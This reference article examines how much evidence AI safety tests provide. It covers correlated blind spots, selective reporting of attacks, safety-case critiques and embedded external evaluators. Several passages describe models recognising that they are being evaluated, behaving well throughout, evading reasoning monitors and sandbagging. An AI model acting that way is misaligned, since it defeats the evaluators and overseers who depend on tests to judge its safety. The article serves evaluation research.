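A developer may report that a model passed several tests and treat each pass as separate evidence. Suppose three tests each miss hidden knowledge 20% of the time, and a model without hidden knowledge always passes. If the tests' errors are independent, all three miss the knowledge only 0.8% of the time, so three passes cut the odds that the model has hidden knowledge by a factor of 125.

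Now suppose that in 10% of flawed models, the knowledge is in a form that none of the tests can detect. Write *s* for that share and *m* for each test's chance of missing the knowledge in the other models. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 20%, *m* has to be about 11%. The chance that all three tests miss is:

s + (1 − s)m³ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10

The three results together cut the odds only about tenfold, and no number of further tests with the same blind spot could do better.

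The DeepMind reviewers, for example, judged the stealth evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro to be "less independent than the raw count suggests". A developer gets more evidence by combining tests that fail for different reasons. A canary check can miss knowledge from unmarked documents, while a fine-tuning attack can miss knowledge because its training was poor.

### Models that recognise a test

The same calculation applies if a model can detect that it is being tested, with *s* as the chance that a flawed model recognises the whole set of tests and behaves well throughout. Kaur makes a similar argument using information theory. If the model adopts a single strategy once it detects signs of a test, every result reflects that one decision, so adding tests cannot provide more information than the decision contains.

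OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues call behaviour that undermines oversight a major practical challenge for safety testing.

This weakens the fourth premise of the claim tree even if the model has no hidden aims, because it may have learned to be more careful with anything that looks like a test. Chat-based tests are probably the most affected. Fine-tuning can sometimes overcome the problem, as it did for the sandbagging models of Taylor and colleagues. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps testers look for signs that it recognises a test, but it helps less when the model can hide those signs.

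### Defences tuned to the test

A defence may pass a test because its designers built it to resist that particular attack, as with the unlearning method MCU. The safety case should state which attacks the designers knew about and include at least one they didn't know about. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep sets of test prompts under controlled access, because developers can tune their models to any public benchmark.

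### Developers choosing which attacks to report

Suppose each of 20 attacks independently has an even chance of breaking a flawed model and never breaks a sound one. If the developer picks one attack in advance and it fails, the odds of a flaw are halved. But if the developer runs all 20 and reports only one that failed, the report is almost no evidence that the model is sound, because all but about one in a million flawed models would survive at least one attack.

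This can happen even when the developer is honest. A team might drop an attack because it seemed buggy, or keep adjusting a defence until the latest test came out well. Kaur recommends registering the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. The developer should also list every attack it ran, including abandoned ones.

How evaluators analyse the results can matter as much as which attack they choose. METR (2026) warned that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how its evaluators detected and treated certain behaviour by the model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post because it drew on sensitive information.

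### Confirmation bias in safety cases

Some critics think the format encourages this kind of selection, because a developer arguing that its model is safe may look for supporting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that the developer has to confirm only one compelling argument and can then stop testing. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

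Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe safety cases done badly. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", meaning a document that rubber-stamps a decision. In a proper case, the developer gathers evidence about risks throughout development and keeps revising the case until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues consider Bowen and colleagues' version a straw man, but suspect that AI researchers may have encouraged it by habitually writing the case just before deployment.

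DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert. Reviewers of that argument looked for counter-examples and quickly found two that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying bad code. The reviewers also judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

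Outsiders therefore found counter-examples that DeepMind's published argument had missed. They could do so only because DeepMind had stated its premises publicly, which a plain collection of test results would not have required. The reviewers also judged the document by the standard of a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had ever used it for one.

Their main remedy is for reviewers to start by assuming the system is unsafe and build "counter-cases", structured arguments against the safety case. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases* similarly proposed that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection counts for less against using counter-cases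 in reviews.

Attempts to quantify confidence in a whole safety argument have not worked well so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a formal method to a cyberattack inability argument and found confidence hard to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the argument. Formal weighing made the DeepMind reviewers examine the evidence more carefully, but they did not find the outputs directly useful. The likelihood ratios in this reference are therefore better suited to checking whether a single test could have moved the odds much than to producing a final probability of safety.

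### Current rules and outside assessors

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods and that they need to keep checking whether their safeguards work. A single round of red teaming before release would not meet the need for continued checks.

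Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. An encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator and for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on benchmark performance, which is a weak basis for exempting a model from jailbreak tests because even models trained with the same recipe can have different weaknesses.

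American developers have gone further by voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims. Such tests often covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss risks from a company's internal use of a model and provide little evidence about whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment.

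In September 2026, AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, which publishes its own risk assessments, would get access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

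OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Such a review could catch selective reporting, which an outsider could not do just by running more tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

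Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The proposal concerns models that scheme against their developers, but it would suit claims about unlearning, filtering and safeguards equally well. The approach works only if developers word their claims precisely enough for evaluators to prove them wrong.

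Redactions limit how much a public report can establish. After METR published a report on AI research at Anthropic, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the report's redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied in December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial solution. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI with limited access, and OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.
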